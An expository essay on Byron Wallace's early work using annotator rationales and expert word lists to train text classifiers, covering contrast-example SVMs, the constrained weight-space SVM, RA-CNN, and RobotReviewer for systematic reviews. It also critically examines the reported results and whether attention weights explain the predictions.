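# Byron Wallace's early work on training text classifiers with human rationales

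## Two kinds of human reasons, and how linear classifiers used them

Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, now works on interpreting the language models being introduced into health care, as the university describes in *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*. He came to medical text as a graduate student at Tufts University, where his adviser Carla Brodley and the physician Thomas Trikalinos drew him into the field, according to Geary's *How a Data Science Professor May Help Your Doctor*.

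People who label documents to train a classifier usually know why each document belongs in its class, but ordinary training discards that knowledge. Much of Wallace's early work deals with this problem. Researchers have tried to keep the knowledge in two forms. A rationale is a passage that someone marks as evidence for a document's label, such as the sentence in a film review that shows the critic's verdict. A labelled feature is a word that an expert has linked to one class, regardless of which document it appears in.

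### Text classifiers and the price of a doctor's label

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or medical abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. It learns from examples that people have already sorted. The classifiers in this section ignore word order and represent each document as a vector x with one entry per vocabulary word, which is non-zero if the word occurs in the document. A linear classifier has a vector w that contains a weight for each word. It multiplies each entry of x by the word's weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the total, w·x + b.

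Many sets of weights may fit the same examples. A support vector machine (SVM) takes the set that separates the classes by the widest margin it can. With y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Small weights correspond to a wide margin. The slack ξᵢ is how far document i falls short of that margin, and C sets the penalty for falling short.

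A label applies to a whole document, so an SVM needs many labeled documents to work out which words mattered, and in medicine labeling them takes many hours of a doctor's time. A systematic review, for example, gathers and appraises all the research on one clinical question under rules fixed in advance. Reviewers run a broad search, read every title and abstract it returns, which is called citation screening, and fetch the full text of any study that might qualify. In *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews*, Wallace, Trikalinos and colleagues (2010) put the usual load at 2,000 to 5,000 abstracts, of which at most a few dozen end up in the review. An experienced reviewer, usually a physician, reads about two abstracts a minute, so 5,000 take about 40 hours, and difficult topics take several times as long. Reviewers can't simply read fewer abstracts, because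 missing a study threatens the validity of the whole review. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI*, a recent validation study, still puts a systematic review at a thousand hours or more and lists screening among the three main parts of the work.

If each label is this expensive, it may make sense to ask the annotator for more than the label, as long as that takes little extra effort.

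### Marked passages and contrast examples

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed collecting annotators' reasons along with their labels. Their annotators read film reviews and highlighted words and phrases that recommended seeing the film or advised against it. Model answers included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". Annotators could mark passages as they noticed them and skim the plot summary, and they did not have to find every relevant passage.

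An SVM has no direct use for a highlighted phrase. Zaidan and colleagues therefore made contrast examples, copies of a document from which a rationale has been removed. A review with eight rationales yields eight copies, each lacking one of them. The classifier should be less sure of the copy than of the original, because the copy lacks evidence that a person found important. It does not have to move the copy into the other class. (Researchers later used the same kind of deletion to test the explanations that models give.) If x is the original and v the copy, the new condition is

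y·w·(x − v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ).

The left side is the rationale's contribution to the score, measured toward the correct class. The constant μ is the drop that training should produce when the rationale is removed, and ξ is again a slack variable, with its own penalty weight K.

In an invented positive review (y = 1), only three words have nonzero weights: "romance", "enchanting" and the name of a popular actor. The annotator has marked "the romance was enchanting". If the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with b = 0 and entries of 1 for the words present, the review scores 1.0 and just meets the ordinary SVM condition. The contrast example keeps only the actor's name and scores 0.6, a drop of 0.4. With μ = 0.8, the new condition becomes 0.4 ≥ 0.8(1 − ξ), which requires a slack of 0.5. If some weight moves from the actor to "enchanting", so that the weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the review still scores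 1.0, but the contrast example scores 0.2. The drop is now 0.8, which requires no slack. An ordinary SVM would favor the first set of weights, since ½‖w‖² is 0.23 there and 0.27 in the second. The contrast example adds 0.5K to the objective for the first set, so the second has the lower objective when K exceeds 0.08.

The extra conditions need no special software. Dividing each one by μ turns it into an ordinary SVM condition in which (x − v)/μ takes the place of a document, so the user can add these difference vectors to the training set as examples with their own penalty.

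Zaidan and colleagues tried the method on a public collection of 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers marked rationales in 1,800 of them, an average of 8.55 per review, to support the collection's existing labels. They tested on the other 200 reviews and averaged each accuracy over nine overlapping training sets.

| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales for half | Rationales for all |
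|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

With 1,600 reviews, rationales removed about a third of the classifier's errors, and annotating only half of the reviews gave most of that gain. The marked phrases could not replace the rest of the text, however. An SVM trained on the rationales alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with the rationales cut out, and both did worse than the ordinary SVM trained on whole reviews. Contrast examples keep the whole review in the training set and add a hint about which part of it matters.

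How much extra time it takes to mark rationales is less certain. In a separate timing study, two of the authors and two paid students labelled 50 reviews without rationales and another 50 with them. Three of the four took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long per unit of text when they also marked rationales, which Zaidan and colleagues summarise as roughly twice the time. That is a small increase for marking several phrases per review, and their explanation is that a reader has to find some reasons anyway to decide on the label. The fourth annotator, one of the students, took four and a half times as long.

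If marking rationales doubles the annotation time, an annotator could label about 1,600 reviews without rationales in the time it takes to label 800 with them. Accuracy was 89.3% with the 800 and 88.5% with the 1,600. Marking rationales in only half of the 800 would have taken even less time and given 89.2%. These results favor rationales, but only weakly, because the difference of 0.8 points amounts to fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200. At the slower student's pace, an annotator could have labeled about 3,600 reviews without rationales in the time taken to label 800 with them.

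The main results also rest on a single annotator who had helped to invent the method. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) partly addressed this in *Modeling Annotators* by collecting rationales from new annotators. Training on 100 reviews at a time, they found that contrast examples raised accuracy by one or two percentage points for three of these annotators, compared with three points for the original annotator's rationales on the same reviews. They then replaced contrast examples with a probabilistic model of how a person chooses what to highlight, given the word weights that the classifier is trying to learn. With that model, the same rationales raised accuracy by three to six points over a comparable classifier without them, which suggests that contrast examples had left some of the information in the rationales unused.

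### Ranked words and the constrained SVM

Zaidan and colleagues chose film reviews partly because they are pleasant to mark up. Such work is harder to ask of a physician with 5,000 abstracts to screen. In *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011) observed that doctors are "not anxious to supply" a rationale for every document while they conduct a systematic review. The researchers instead used a short list of labelled features for the whole review.

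Their example is a review of whether beta-blockers cause death in patients who have recently had a heart attack. The term "β-blocker" in an abstract strongly suggests that it is relevant, "humans" weakly suggests that it is, and "rats" suggests that it isn't. A physician knows this before reading any abstracts. An SVM trained only on labels would probably need many relevant abstracts, which are rare, to learn that "humans" is a sign of relevance.

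Wallace had used such lists a year before, in *Active Learning for Biomedical Citation Screening* (Wallace, 2010). The system it presented used labelled and ranked words in active learning, where the program picks the documents that the expert labels next. He and his co-authors concluded that experts "can, and should, provide more information than instance labels alone". In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning in Health Informatics* (Wallace, 2012), he calls the combination of labels on documents and labels on words "dual supervision".

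The 2011 method builds the expert's list into the SVM. A linear classifier has one weight for each word, so a belief about words can be expressed as a condition on their weights. Small and colleagues gave three forms of this condition, which four words from film reviews can illustrate.

In the simplest form, polarity, the expert sorts the words into two groups, with "terrific" and "lively" as positive and "muddy" and "terrible" as negative. Training adds a condition for every pair made of one positive and one negative word, four pairs in all, such as

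w(terrific) − w(muddy) ≥ ρ.

Each pair has its own gap ρ, and training determines its size, not the expert. The objective favours large gaps but balances them against fitting the labelled documents and keeping the weights small. The weights also have upper and lower limits, which in the experiments were twice the highest and twice the lowest weight that an ordinary SVM had learned from the same data.

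An expert may also think that "terrific" is better evidence than "lively". Ranks express this as an order, w(terrific) ≥ w(lively) ≥ w(muddy) ≥ w(terrible). The conditions now link only neighbours in the order, so three conditions replace the earlier four. The weakest positive word, "lively", and the weakest negative word, "muddy", count as neighbours, so a single order covers both positive and negative words. Polarity is the special case with only two ranks.

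A ranking doesn't show how far apart the words are. The expert might believe that "terrific" is far more telling than "lively", while "lively" is only slightly more telling than the next word down. Small and colleagues added a shaping function to express this. It takes the rank numbers, 1 for "terrific" and 2 for "lively" (with −1 for "terrible" and −2 for "muddy" on the other side), and returns the relative gap that the expert expects. In the exponential version, the gap between positive words of ranks r and s is e^(−κr) − e^(−κs), where κ is a constant. If κ is 1, the gap between ranks 1 and 2 is 0.233 and the gap between ranks 2 and 3 is 0.086. A linear version makes the gaps between adjacent ranks equal. The expert specifies only the relative sizes of the gaps, and training on the labelled documents sets their scale, with one factor for the positive words and another for the negative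 ones. An ordinary pairwise condition between "lively" and "muddy" keeps the two groups apart.

### Citation screening with the doctors' own lists

Small and colleagues tested this on two systematic reviews that Wallace's group at Tufts had already carried out. Proton Beam covered charged-particle radiation therapy for cancer, and COPD covered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

| | Proton Beam | COPD |
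|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 4,748 | 1,606 |
| Relevant abstracts | 243 | 196 |
| Positive terms | 70, in 6 ranks | 15, in 3 ranks |
| Negative terms | 11, in 3 ranks | 7, in 2 ranks |

An article counted as "relevant" if the reviewers fetched it in full, which is a much lower bar than inclusion. Wallace and colleagues report that only 23 articles were included in the Proton Beam review and 104 in the COPD review. Both word lists reflected expert knowledge and were drawn up independently of the experiment. A clinician who had worked on the Proton Beam review wrote the list for it.

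Small and colleagues used the F2 score instead of accuracy, which would be a poor measure here because a program that rejected every Proton Beam abstract would be right 95% of the time. F2 combines precision P, the share of the selected abstracts that are relevant, with recall R, the share of the relevant abstracts that the classifier selects, and gives recall more weight: F2 = 5PR/(4P + R). A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.78, but if the two values are swapped, the score falls to 0.55.

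The experiments started with 50 relevant abstracts for Proton Beam and 40 for COPD, and added more until all were used. On both reviews, the constrained SVM outperformed every other method tested. Its lead was clearest when there were fewest relevant abstracts to learn from, which is when a doctor's prior knowledge should help most. Small and colleagues also concluded that ranks can improve on plain polarity and that a shaping function can further reduce the need for labelled documents.

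A word list helped a good deal when added to labelled abstracts but did little when used in place of them. Pooling multinomials (Melville and colleagues, 2009) combines a word list with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. It beat the ordinary SVM on Proton Beam at the first three of the five training sizes but did less well on COPD, possibly because the COPD list had only 22 terms. Naive Bayes without a list did poorly on both. The generalised expectation method of Druck and colleagues (2008), which learns from word labels and ignores document labels, mostly trailed the classifiers trained on labelled abstracts, though it is meant for cases with many labelled words and hardly any labelled documents.

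The evidence comes from only two reviews from one research group, and the paper reports no significance tests for these curves. It also doesn't report how long the clinicians spent on their lists, so the saving in expert time, which was the goal, is plausible but was not measured.

### Ranked words against marked passages

Small and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reasons directly, using Zaidan and colleagues' rationales for the film reviews. Contrast examples again beat the ordinary SVM, and the constrained SVM with ranked words beat contrast examples.

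Small and colleagues chose the ranked words with a formula rather than asking a person. They picked 30 positive and 45 negative words by information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word reduces uncertainty about a document's class, and they computed it from the reviews' labels. They acknowledge that this simulates an oracle, an expert who knows which words separate the classes, as others had done before them. But it made the comparison uneven, because the rationales came from a real annotator who highlighted what they noticed, while the formula had tuned the word list to this collection. The paper does not specify whether the formula used only the training reviews. If it used more, then at the smallest training size, 200 reviews, the word list drew on labels that the rationale method did not have. The rationale method they compared against was also the 2007 one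 with contrast examples, although Zaidan and Eisner had by then found a better way to use the same rationales.

The result indicates that a very good word list can beat one annotator's rationales when the classifier is an SVM. I don't think it shows that experts' word lists beat experts' rationales. The lists for the medical data did come from clinicians, but there were no rationales to compare them with.

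The choice between word lists and rationales has to rest on other grounds, and the strongest argument for lists is that they take less of the expert's time. An expert can write a list in one sitting per review, while rationales take extra time on every document that has them. For the Proton Beam review, a list of 81 terms covered 4,748 abstracts. A list also lets the expert grade the evidence, which highlighting does not, and it can include words the expert knows are important but that rarely appear in the documents labelled so far.

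Zaidan and Eisner had set out the case against labelled features three years before the constrained SVM appeared. They argued that a word has no fixed value by itself, because it may be useful only in combination with other words, or only if the classifier does not already use another word that does the same job. It is also unclear whether an annotator who picks out "Apple" in "Apple shares up 3%" has chosen that exact string, any form of the word, the company as opposed to the fruit, or nouns in general. Some classifiers use features that no annotator could read or judge. Their last objection was that labelled features tie everyone who later uses the data to the features in use at the time, whereas a marked passage stays useful when the classifier changes.

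The first of these objections has less force against Small and colleagues, because the expert does not have to assign a number to any word. Their SVM still learns the size of each weight from labelled documents, including the weights of words the expert left out. The objection about reuse is harder to answer. The constrained SVM applies the expert's ranks to individual word weights, and a neural network that reads words in sequence has no single weight for each word. Wallace went back to marked passages when he turned to neural networks, in the rationale-augmented convolutional neural network (RA-CNN) of 2016.

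## How the 2016 network learned from marked sentences

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) presented RA-CNN as the first neural text classifier to learn from rationales. The network estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale, adds up the sentence vectors weighted by those estimates, and classifies the document from the total.

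Zhang and colleagues intended RA-CNN for long documents. Their medical texts were full reports of clinical trials, about 300 sentences each. Reviewers had assessed each trial for risk of bias, meaning whether its design could have distorted its result. Reviewers who make these assessments also record sentences that support them, so the rationales already existed. They were sparse, averaging between 0.15 and 0.31 per article, whereas the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated had about eight rationales in 33 sentences. The film review rationales were phrases, and RA-CNN used the whole sentence containing each one.

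### From words to a sentence vector

RA-CNN processes a sentence the way Yoon Kim proposed in 2014. It replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of unlabelled text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. For the film reviews, Zhang and colleagues started with ready-made vectors from Google News, with 300 numbers per word. For the trial reports, they started with vectors from biomedical articles, with 200 numbers per word. A sentence of n words becomes a table A with n rows.

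The network then slides filters down the table. A filter is a smaller table of weights, W, that covers h neighbouring words. At each position the network multiplies the overlapping entries, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero:

fᵢ = max(0, W · A[i to i + h − 1]), for i = 1, …, n − h + 1.

Max pooling keeps only the largest of these values, so each filter yields one number measuring how strongly its pattern occurs anywhere in the sentence. RA-CNN has 20 filters for each of three heights (3, 4 and 5 words), so every sentence, long or short, becomes a vector x of 60 numbers.

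Filters can pick up phrases whose meaning differs from that of their individual words. From an unfavourable review of *The English Patient*, RA-CNN extracted a sentence beginning "the only redeeming qualities about this film are" and praising the acting and the desert photography. A classifier that weighs words one at a time would probably count "redeeming", "fine" and "beautiful" in the film's favour, but a filter spanning three words can learn that "the only redeeming" indicates a negative review.

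### Weighting the sentences

Next, a small classifier assigns each sentence to one of three classes. A rationale from a positive document is a positive rationale, a rationale from a negative document is a negative rationale, and every other sentence is neutral. The classifier has one vector of weights per class, and it turns the three resulting scores into probabilities with a softmax:

p(k) = exp(wₖ · x) / [exp(w_pos · x) + exp(w_neg · x) + exp(w_neutral · x)].

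If the scores are 2 for positive and 0 for the other two classes, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The sentence's weight in the document is the larger of its two rationale probabilities, here 0.79. With xⱼ for the vector of sentence j, the document vector is

d = Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼ, where aⱼ = max(p_pos, p_neg) for sentence j.

A final layer, with its own weights v_pos and v_neg, classifies the document:

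P(positive) = exp(v_pos · d) / [exp(v_pos · d) + exp(v_neg · d)].

Zhang and colleagues also built a version called Doc-CNN that sums the sentence vectors without weighting them. In a 300-sentence article, Doc-CNN gives the one sentence about how the investigators concealed the treatment no more weight than a sentence about the study's funding. If RA-CNN weights that sentence at 0.9 and a neutral one at 0.05, the relevant sentence counts eighteen times as much.

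A sentence with p_pos = 0.9 and a sentence with p_neg = 0.9 enter the sum with the same weight, because aⱼ does not depend on which of the two probabilities was larger. The final layer must infer from the sentence vectors which class each one supports.

### Sentences first, then documents

RA-CNN trains in two stages. It first learns to classify sentences by adjusting the word vectors, the filters and the sentence classifier's weights w to minimise cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to a sentence's correct class. The network then trains on whole documents and their labels. It keeps adjusting the word vectors and filters and learns the final layer's weights v, but w stays fixed.

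The sentence probabilities can still change while w is held fixed, because they also depend on the sentence vectors, which change whenever the filters do. Document training optimizes only for correct document labels, so its objective doesn't penalize a change that moves a sentence's weight away from what the annotators marked if more documents are classified correctly as a result.

In the articles that reviewers had assessed for proper randomisation, only about one sentence in 1,000 was a rationale, so a classifier could be right about 99.9% of the time by calling every sentence neutral. Zhang and colleagues therefore downsampled the sentences before each pass through the training data so that the three classes were equally common.

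Balanced training makes the probabilities too high for real articles. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on the balanced sample and gives a sentence a 0.9 probability of being a positive rationale and 0.05 for each of the other classes. In articles where one sentence in 1,000 is a rationale and half of the rationales are positive, the sentence's actual chance of being a positive rationale is a little under 1%. The weights can still rank sentences usefully. But neutral sentences also receive more weight than they would without balancing, and an article contains hundreds of them.

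Zhang and colleagues mention two alternatives that did worse, but give no figures for either. The first was alternating between the two tasks during training, a common approach that "does not work well here". The second was merging the positive and negative rationales into a single class. They don't say why three classes were better than two, but one likely reason is that praise and complaint use different words, and with a merged class the network has to recognise both using one set of weights.

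### Attention with and without human marks

Attention is a part of a neural network that gives each piece of the input a weight before the network sums the pieces. The weighted sum in RA-CNN fits that description. Attention usually learns its weights from the same labels as the rest of the network, though, without anyone pointing out which pieces matter. To find out what the human marks added, Zhang and colleagues built a comparison model, AT-CNN, which learns its sentence weights from document labels alone. They adapted it from an attention network that Zichao Yang and colleagues had published the same year. AT-CNN computes

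uⱼ = tanh(M xⱼ + b),

aⱼ = exp(c · uⱼ) / Σₘ exp(c · uₘ),

d = Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼ.

The tanh function squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The network learns M, b and c during training. The vector c acts as a template for an important sentence, and the more closely a sentence's uⱼ matches it, the more weight the sentence gets.

The two models also scale their weights differently. In AT-CNN, the weights of a document's sentences always add up to 1, even if no sentence contains useful evidence, so one sentence can gain weight only if others lose it. RA-CNN weights each sentence independently and can give all of them low weights. This suits the trial reports, which averaged at most 0.31 rationales per article, so at least two-thirds of the articles had none.

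Attention can sometimes find the evidence without marked sentences. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, studied a simple classifier with one attention layer over words. They assumed that each text contains exactly one telling word, which occurs only in texts of one class, and that all its other words are equally common in both classes. Under further technical conditions, they proved that if training settles on a direction, attention gives these telling words the highest weight. It may also select some irrelevant words unless a further assumption holds. A two-layer model trained on film and restaurant reviews behaved similarly. Trial reports are much harder, because the model has to learn from a single label which of 300 sentences mattered, and many of the others may happen to correlate with that label.

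RA-CNN sums over sentences as AT-CNN does, but it learns how to weight them from the annotators' marks, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe rationales as "supervised attention". *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) uses the term in the same way. The 2016 paper also proposed a hybrid for future work, in which training would penalize an ordinary attention layer whenever its weights disagreed with the marked sentences. Unlike RA-CNN's second stage, this penalty would keep pulling the weights toward the human marks while the network learned to classify documents.

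### Whether the highest-weighted sentences moved the result most

RA-CNN can show its highest-weighted sentences alongside its classification of a document. Zhang and colleagues present these sentences as an explanation of the classification and say they are "by construction" the ones that "most influenced the final document classification".

"Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification" gives two rules for ranking sentences, and they can disagree. It ranks the sentences of a document classified as positive by p_pos when describing the model, but by the larger of p_pos and p_neg when discussing the results. Suppose a review classified as positive contains a sharp complaint with p_neg = 0.9 and some praise with p_pos = 0.7. The first rule ranks the praise above the complaint, and the second reverses that order.

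Neither ranking follows from how the network computes its answer. With two classes, only the difference between the final layer's weight vectors matters. If v = v_pos − v_neg, then P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where the document's score is

s = v · d = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ).

To score a document, the network multiplies each sentence's weight, aⱼ, by the score of its vector, v · xⱼ, and adds up the results. Ranking the sentences by weight alone leaves out v · xⱼ.

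An invented document shows how much this can matter. It has two sentences with substantial weights, A and B, and 100 neutral ones. Its total score is 1.13, which gives it a 76% probability of being positive.

| | Weight | Score of the vector | Contribution | P(positive) without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Sentence B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 66% |
| 100 neutral sentences | 0.05 each | 0.1 each | 0.50 together | 65% |

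The model would display sentence A, although sentence B moved the score two and a half times as far. The neutral sentences together moved it further than either, which no short list of sentences would show. In this example the neutral sentences all move the score in the same direction, but in a real document some would move it the other way and partly cancel the rest. A sentence with a high weight can even count against the predicted class, if v · xⱼ has the opposite sign.

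Such mismatches are possible because a sentence's weight depends on w and its score on v, and the network learns w and v from different labels. There is some reason to expect w and v to agree fairly often, because both act on the same 60 numbers. Sentence training has also already shaped the filters to tell positive rationales, negative rationales and neutral sentences apart, and those patterns are probably useful to the final layer too. But agreement is not guaranteed, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often it occurs. The four extracted sentences they print all fit their documents' labels. One, from a trial at low risk of bias, reads "The study was performed double blind". A reader can see that this supports the verdict, but not how much it contributed to the score.

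Later researchers found the same gap in other networks. In *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that look for tumours in microscope slides. These classifiers have the same structure as RA-CNN, but the weighted sum they pass to a linear layer is of image patches instead of sentences. Cai, Huang and colleagues derived the same product of weight and score, and built their own method on scores of that kind instead of on attention weights. The language model BERT often gives large attention weights to punctuation and the markers that separate passages. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed that the vectors multiplied by those weights tend to be short, so they add little to the sum.

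A vector's direction matters as well as its length. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) used several measures of importance to choose which words' vectors to remove from the attention layers of four open language models. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which words the models' predictions depended on, and a measure that combined weight, length and direction was the best. In RA-CNN, the factor v · xⱼ already reflects length and direction, because it is large only if the sentence vector is long enough and points in roughly the same direction as the final layer's weight vector, v.

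RA-CNN is easier to explain than many other networks because it encodes each sentence separately. The vector xⱼ for a sentence contains nothing from the rest of the document, so its weight refers to that sentence alone. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information along, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains that an attention weight in such a network refers to the word in its context, not to the word by itself. But separate encoding also means that RA-CNN cannot interpret a sentence such as "This was not done", whose meaning depends on the sentence before it.

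The same design would have allowed exact explanations. Classifying a document already produces every aⱼ and xⱼ, so one more multiplication per sentence gives each sentence's contribution to the score. Deleting a sentence removes its term and leaves the others unchanged, which is how the last column of the table works. In AT-CNN, a deletion would also change all the remaining weights, since they must still add up to 1. If Zhang and colleagues had ranked sentences by aⱼ(v · xⱼ), the top sentences would have been, by construction, those that moved the score most toward the predicted class.

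Researchers still train models on rationales before using them as weights. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) first train a rationale selector on passages marked by people. Their detector of moral language then weights the words of a text by a learned mixture of the selector's output and ordinary attention.

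## Whether rationales made the classifiers more accurate

RA-CNN was more accurate than every other classifier Zhang and colleagues tried, on both film reviews and reports of clinical trials. It is harder to tell how much of this advantage came from the rationales, because the most accurate of the other classifiers used them too. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare marking passages with the obvious alternative of labeling more documents.

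### Judging a trial's risk of bias

A trial can mislead if, for example, doctors steer the sicker patients away from the new drug. People who write systematic reviews therefore judge each trial's risk of bias, often with a checklist from Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose members write such reviews. The 2016 experiments covered four of its domains:

- Random sequence generation: did the trial assign patients to treatments in a truly random way?
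- Allocation concealment: could the person assigning patients have known, or influenced, which treatment came next?
- Blinding of participants and personnel: did patients or staff know who was getting which treatment?
- Blinding of outcome assessment: did the people who measured the results know?

The reviewer rates each domain as low, high or unclear risk. These ratings are partly subjective, so reviewers also record their reasons, often by quoting the trial report. In an example from *Automating Risk of Bias Assessment for Clinical Trials* (Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, 2014), the reviewer rated allocation concealment as low risk and quoted a statement that a research coordinator "held this sequence independently and remotely". An experienced reviewer needs about 20 minutes to complete the checklist for one trial, and two reviewers usually complete it separately.

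### Labels and quotations from Cochrane's database

Cochrane's database of reviews already contained the ratings and many of the quotations, so the three researchers did not hire annotators. For the system described a year later in *RobotReviewer* (Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, 2015), they collected the full text of 12,808 trial reports and had a program search each one for the sentences that reviewers had quoted. Deriving labels from an existing database is called distant supervision. It is cheap, but some of the labels it produces are wrong. They merged the "high" and "unclear" ratings into one class, as reviewers often do.

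A reviewer typically quotes one or two sentences, even when the article contains more evidence, and many reviewers quote nothing. In 2014 the researchers found quotations for only 3,529 of the more than 52,000 trials they had matched to published articles. The program labelled every unquoted sentence as irrelevant, so RA-CNN's sentence training treated some good evidence as neutral. The scarcity of rationales in the 2016 data therefore reflects how often reviewers quoted something the program could find, rather than how often the articles contained evidence.

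RobotReviewer's first classifier was an SVM with one feature for a word appearing anywhere in the article and another for the same word appearing in a supporting sentence. "Computer" in a sentence about randomisation suggests that a computer generated the sequence, which lowers the risk of bias, while elsewhere it may mean very little. During training, the supporting sentences were the quoted ones. For a new article, a separate SVM predicted which sentences were supporting.

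The classifier was also "multi-task", meaning it learned all the domains together. For each domain, it added two weights for each feature, one shared by all domains and one specific to that domain. The shared weights let it use data from other domains for a domain that has little of its own, which helps if trials that are flawed in one domain tend to be flawed in others.

Marshall and colleagues tested the SVM on trials that at least two Cochrane reviews had assessed. Across six domains it was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an ordinary SVM and 78.3% for the second human review. The supporting sentences may not account for the whole gain of 1.7 points, since the ordinary SVM also lacked the shared weights. The researchers add that the test was too small to establish differences between their models.

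In a separate test, twenty experienced reviewers rated sentences without knowing who or what had chosen them. The program's top three extracted sentences included a highly relevant one for 60.4% of trials, compared with 56.5% for the passages quoted in Cochrane reviews. But the reviews quoted only 1.3 sentences per trial on average, and the program's top sentence alone was highly relevant for 45.0% of trials.

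### The 2016 results

Zhang and colleagues compared the classifiers by cross-validation. They split the trial reports into five parts and the film reviews into nine, and tested on each part after training on the rest. Because training is partly random, they ran this procedure five times for each neural network and averaged the results.

| | Documents | Rationales per document | RA-CNN | AT-CNN | Best SVM |
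|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 8,399 | 0.31 | 77.42% | 74.14% | 76.15% |
| Allocation concealment | 11,512 | 0.15 | 76.14% | 73.66% | 74.11% |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 7,997 | 0.21 | 76.47% | 74.29% | 76.33% |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 2,706 | 0.20 | 69.67% | 63.34% | 67.50% |
| Film reviews | 1,800 | 8.0 | 90.43% | 86.69% | 88.89% |

RA-CNN beat the best SVM by 1.3 to 2.2 points on four of the five collections, and even its worst run on each of those was ahead. On the fifth, blinding of participants and personnel, it led by only 0.14 points, or about 11 of 7,997 articles. Its five runs there ranged from 76.15% to 76.75%, which includes the SVM's score, so the two are effectively tied. The differences between runs reflect only the randomness in training, and a different sample of articles could have changed any of the scores by more.

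The best SVM also used rationales in every collection. It was the contrast-example SVM for allocation concealment and the films, and the multi-task SVM for the other three. The last column is therefore mostly a comparison between kinds of classifier. AT-CNN is a better control for the rationales because it learned its sentence weights from document labels alone. RA-CNN beat it by 2.2 to 6.3 points, and beat Doc-CNN, which does not weight sentences, by a similar margin. Learning weights without human marks helped little. AT-CNN was 1.5 points ahead of Doc-CNN on random sequence generation and 0.7 ahead on allocation concealment, but no better on the rest.

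The rationales very probably made the neural network, RA-CNN, more accurate. RA-CNN uses them first to train its filters and then to weight sentences, and either use could have improved accuracy. Testing a network with the same pretrained filters but equal sentence weights would have separated the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

The evidence for SVMs is weaker. On the film reviews, the contrast-example SVM was about two points better than an SVM trained on single words and word pairs. On the trial reports, it was 2.3 points worse on random sequence generation, 1.0 worse on blinding of outcome assessment, and about equal on the other two domains. The paper does not specify whether the contrast-example SVM also used word pairs. If it used only single words, the fair comparison is with the single-word SVM, which it outperformed on all five collections.

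The shortage of quotations may also have made contrast examples less effective, since they can be made only where someone has marked a passage. The 1,800 film reviews contained about 14,400 rationale sentences, while the 11,512 articles on allocation concealment contained about 1,700. RA-CNN learns to recognize rationales and then predicts them in every article, including the great majority that have none marked.

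Zhang and colleagues also list human accuracy for the four medical domains, from 78.1% for blinding of participants and personnel to 85.0% for random sequence generation. They warn that these figures are "not directly comparable" with the models' scores. The human figures come from the subset of trials that two experts had assessed, with one of the two arbitrarily counted as correct, so they measure how often the experts agreed. That agreement may be unusually high, since *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* notes that numerous studies have found low agreement between people using the Cochrane checklist, and Marshall and colleagues suggest that two Cochrane reviews covering the same trial often come from the same group.

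### RA-CNN in the working system

*Automating Biomedical Evidence Synthesis* (Marshall, Kuiper and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of RobotReviewer that uses both RA-CNN and the SVM. It averages the two models' probabilities that a trial is at low risk. To choose which sentences to show, it merges the models' rankings with a Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The paper reports a gain of one to two percentage points from RA-CNN, which fits the table except for the near-tie.

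Two years later, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues tested the combined system with 41 volunteers in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019). Each volunteer assessed four articles, two of them with RobotReviewer's suggestions already filled in. Volunteers averaged 755 seconds per article with suggestions and 824 without. After adjusting for how fast each person worked, the researchers estimated a time saving of 25%. Participants kept 91% of the suggested judgements and left 62% of the highlighted passages unchanged.

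That is a good sign for usability, but people may accept a suggestion because it is already on the screen. Agreement is lower when reviewers work independently of the program. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which used RobotReviewer to rate those trials, cites an average agreement of 65% between the system and human raters, ranging from 39% to 91% across domains. Human raters agreed with each other 79% of the time.

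### Rationales or more labels

Zhang and colleagues kept the set of documents fixed and asked whether adding rationales helped. That question made sense for Cochrane's data, where the quotations already existed. A team that pays annotators also has to ask whether spending the same time on extra labels would raise accuracy more.

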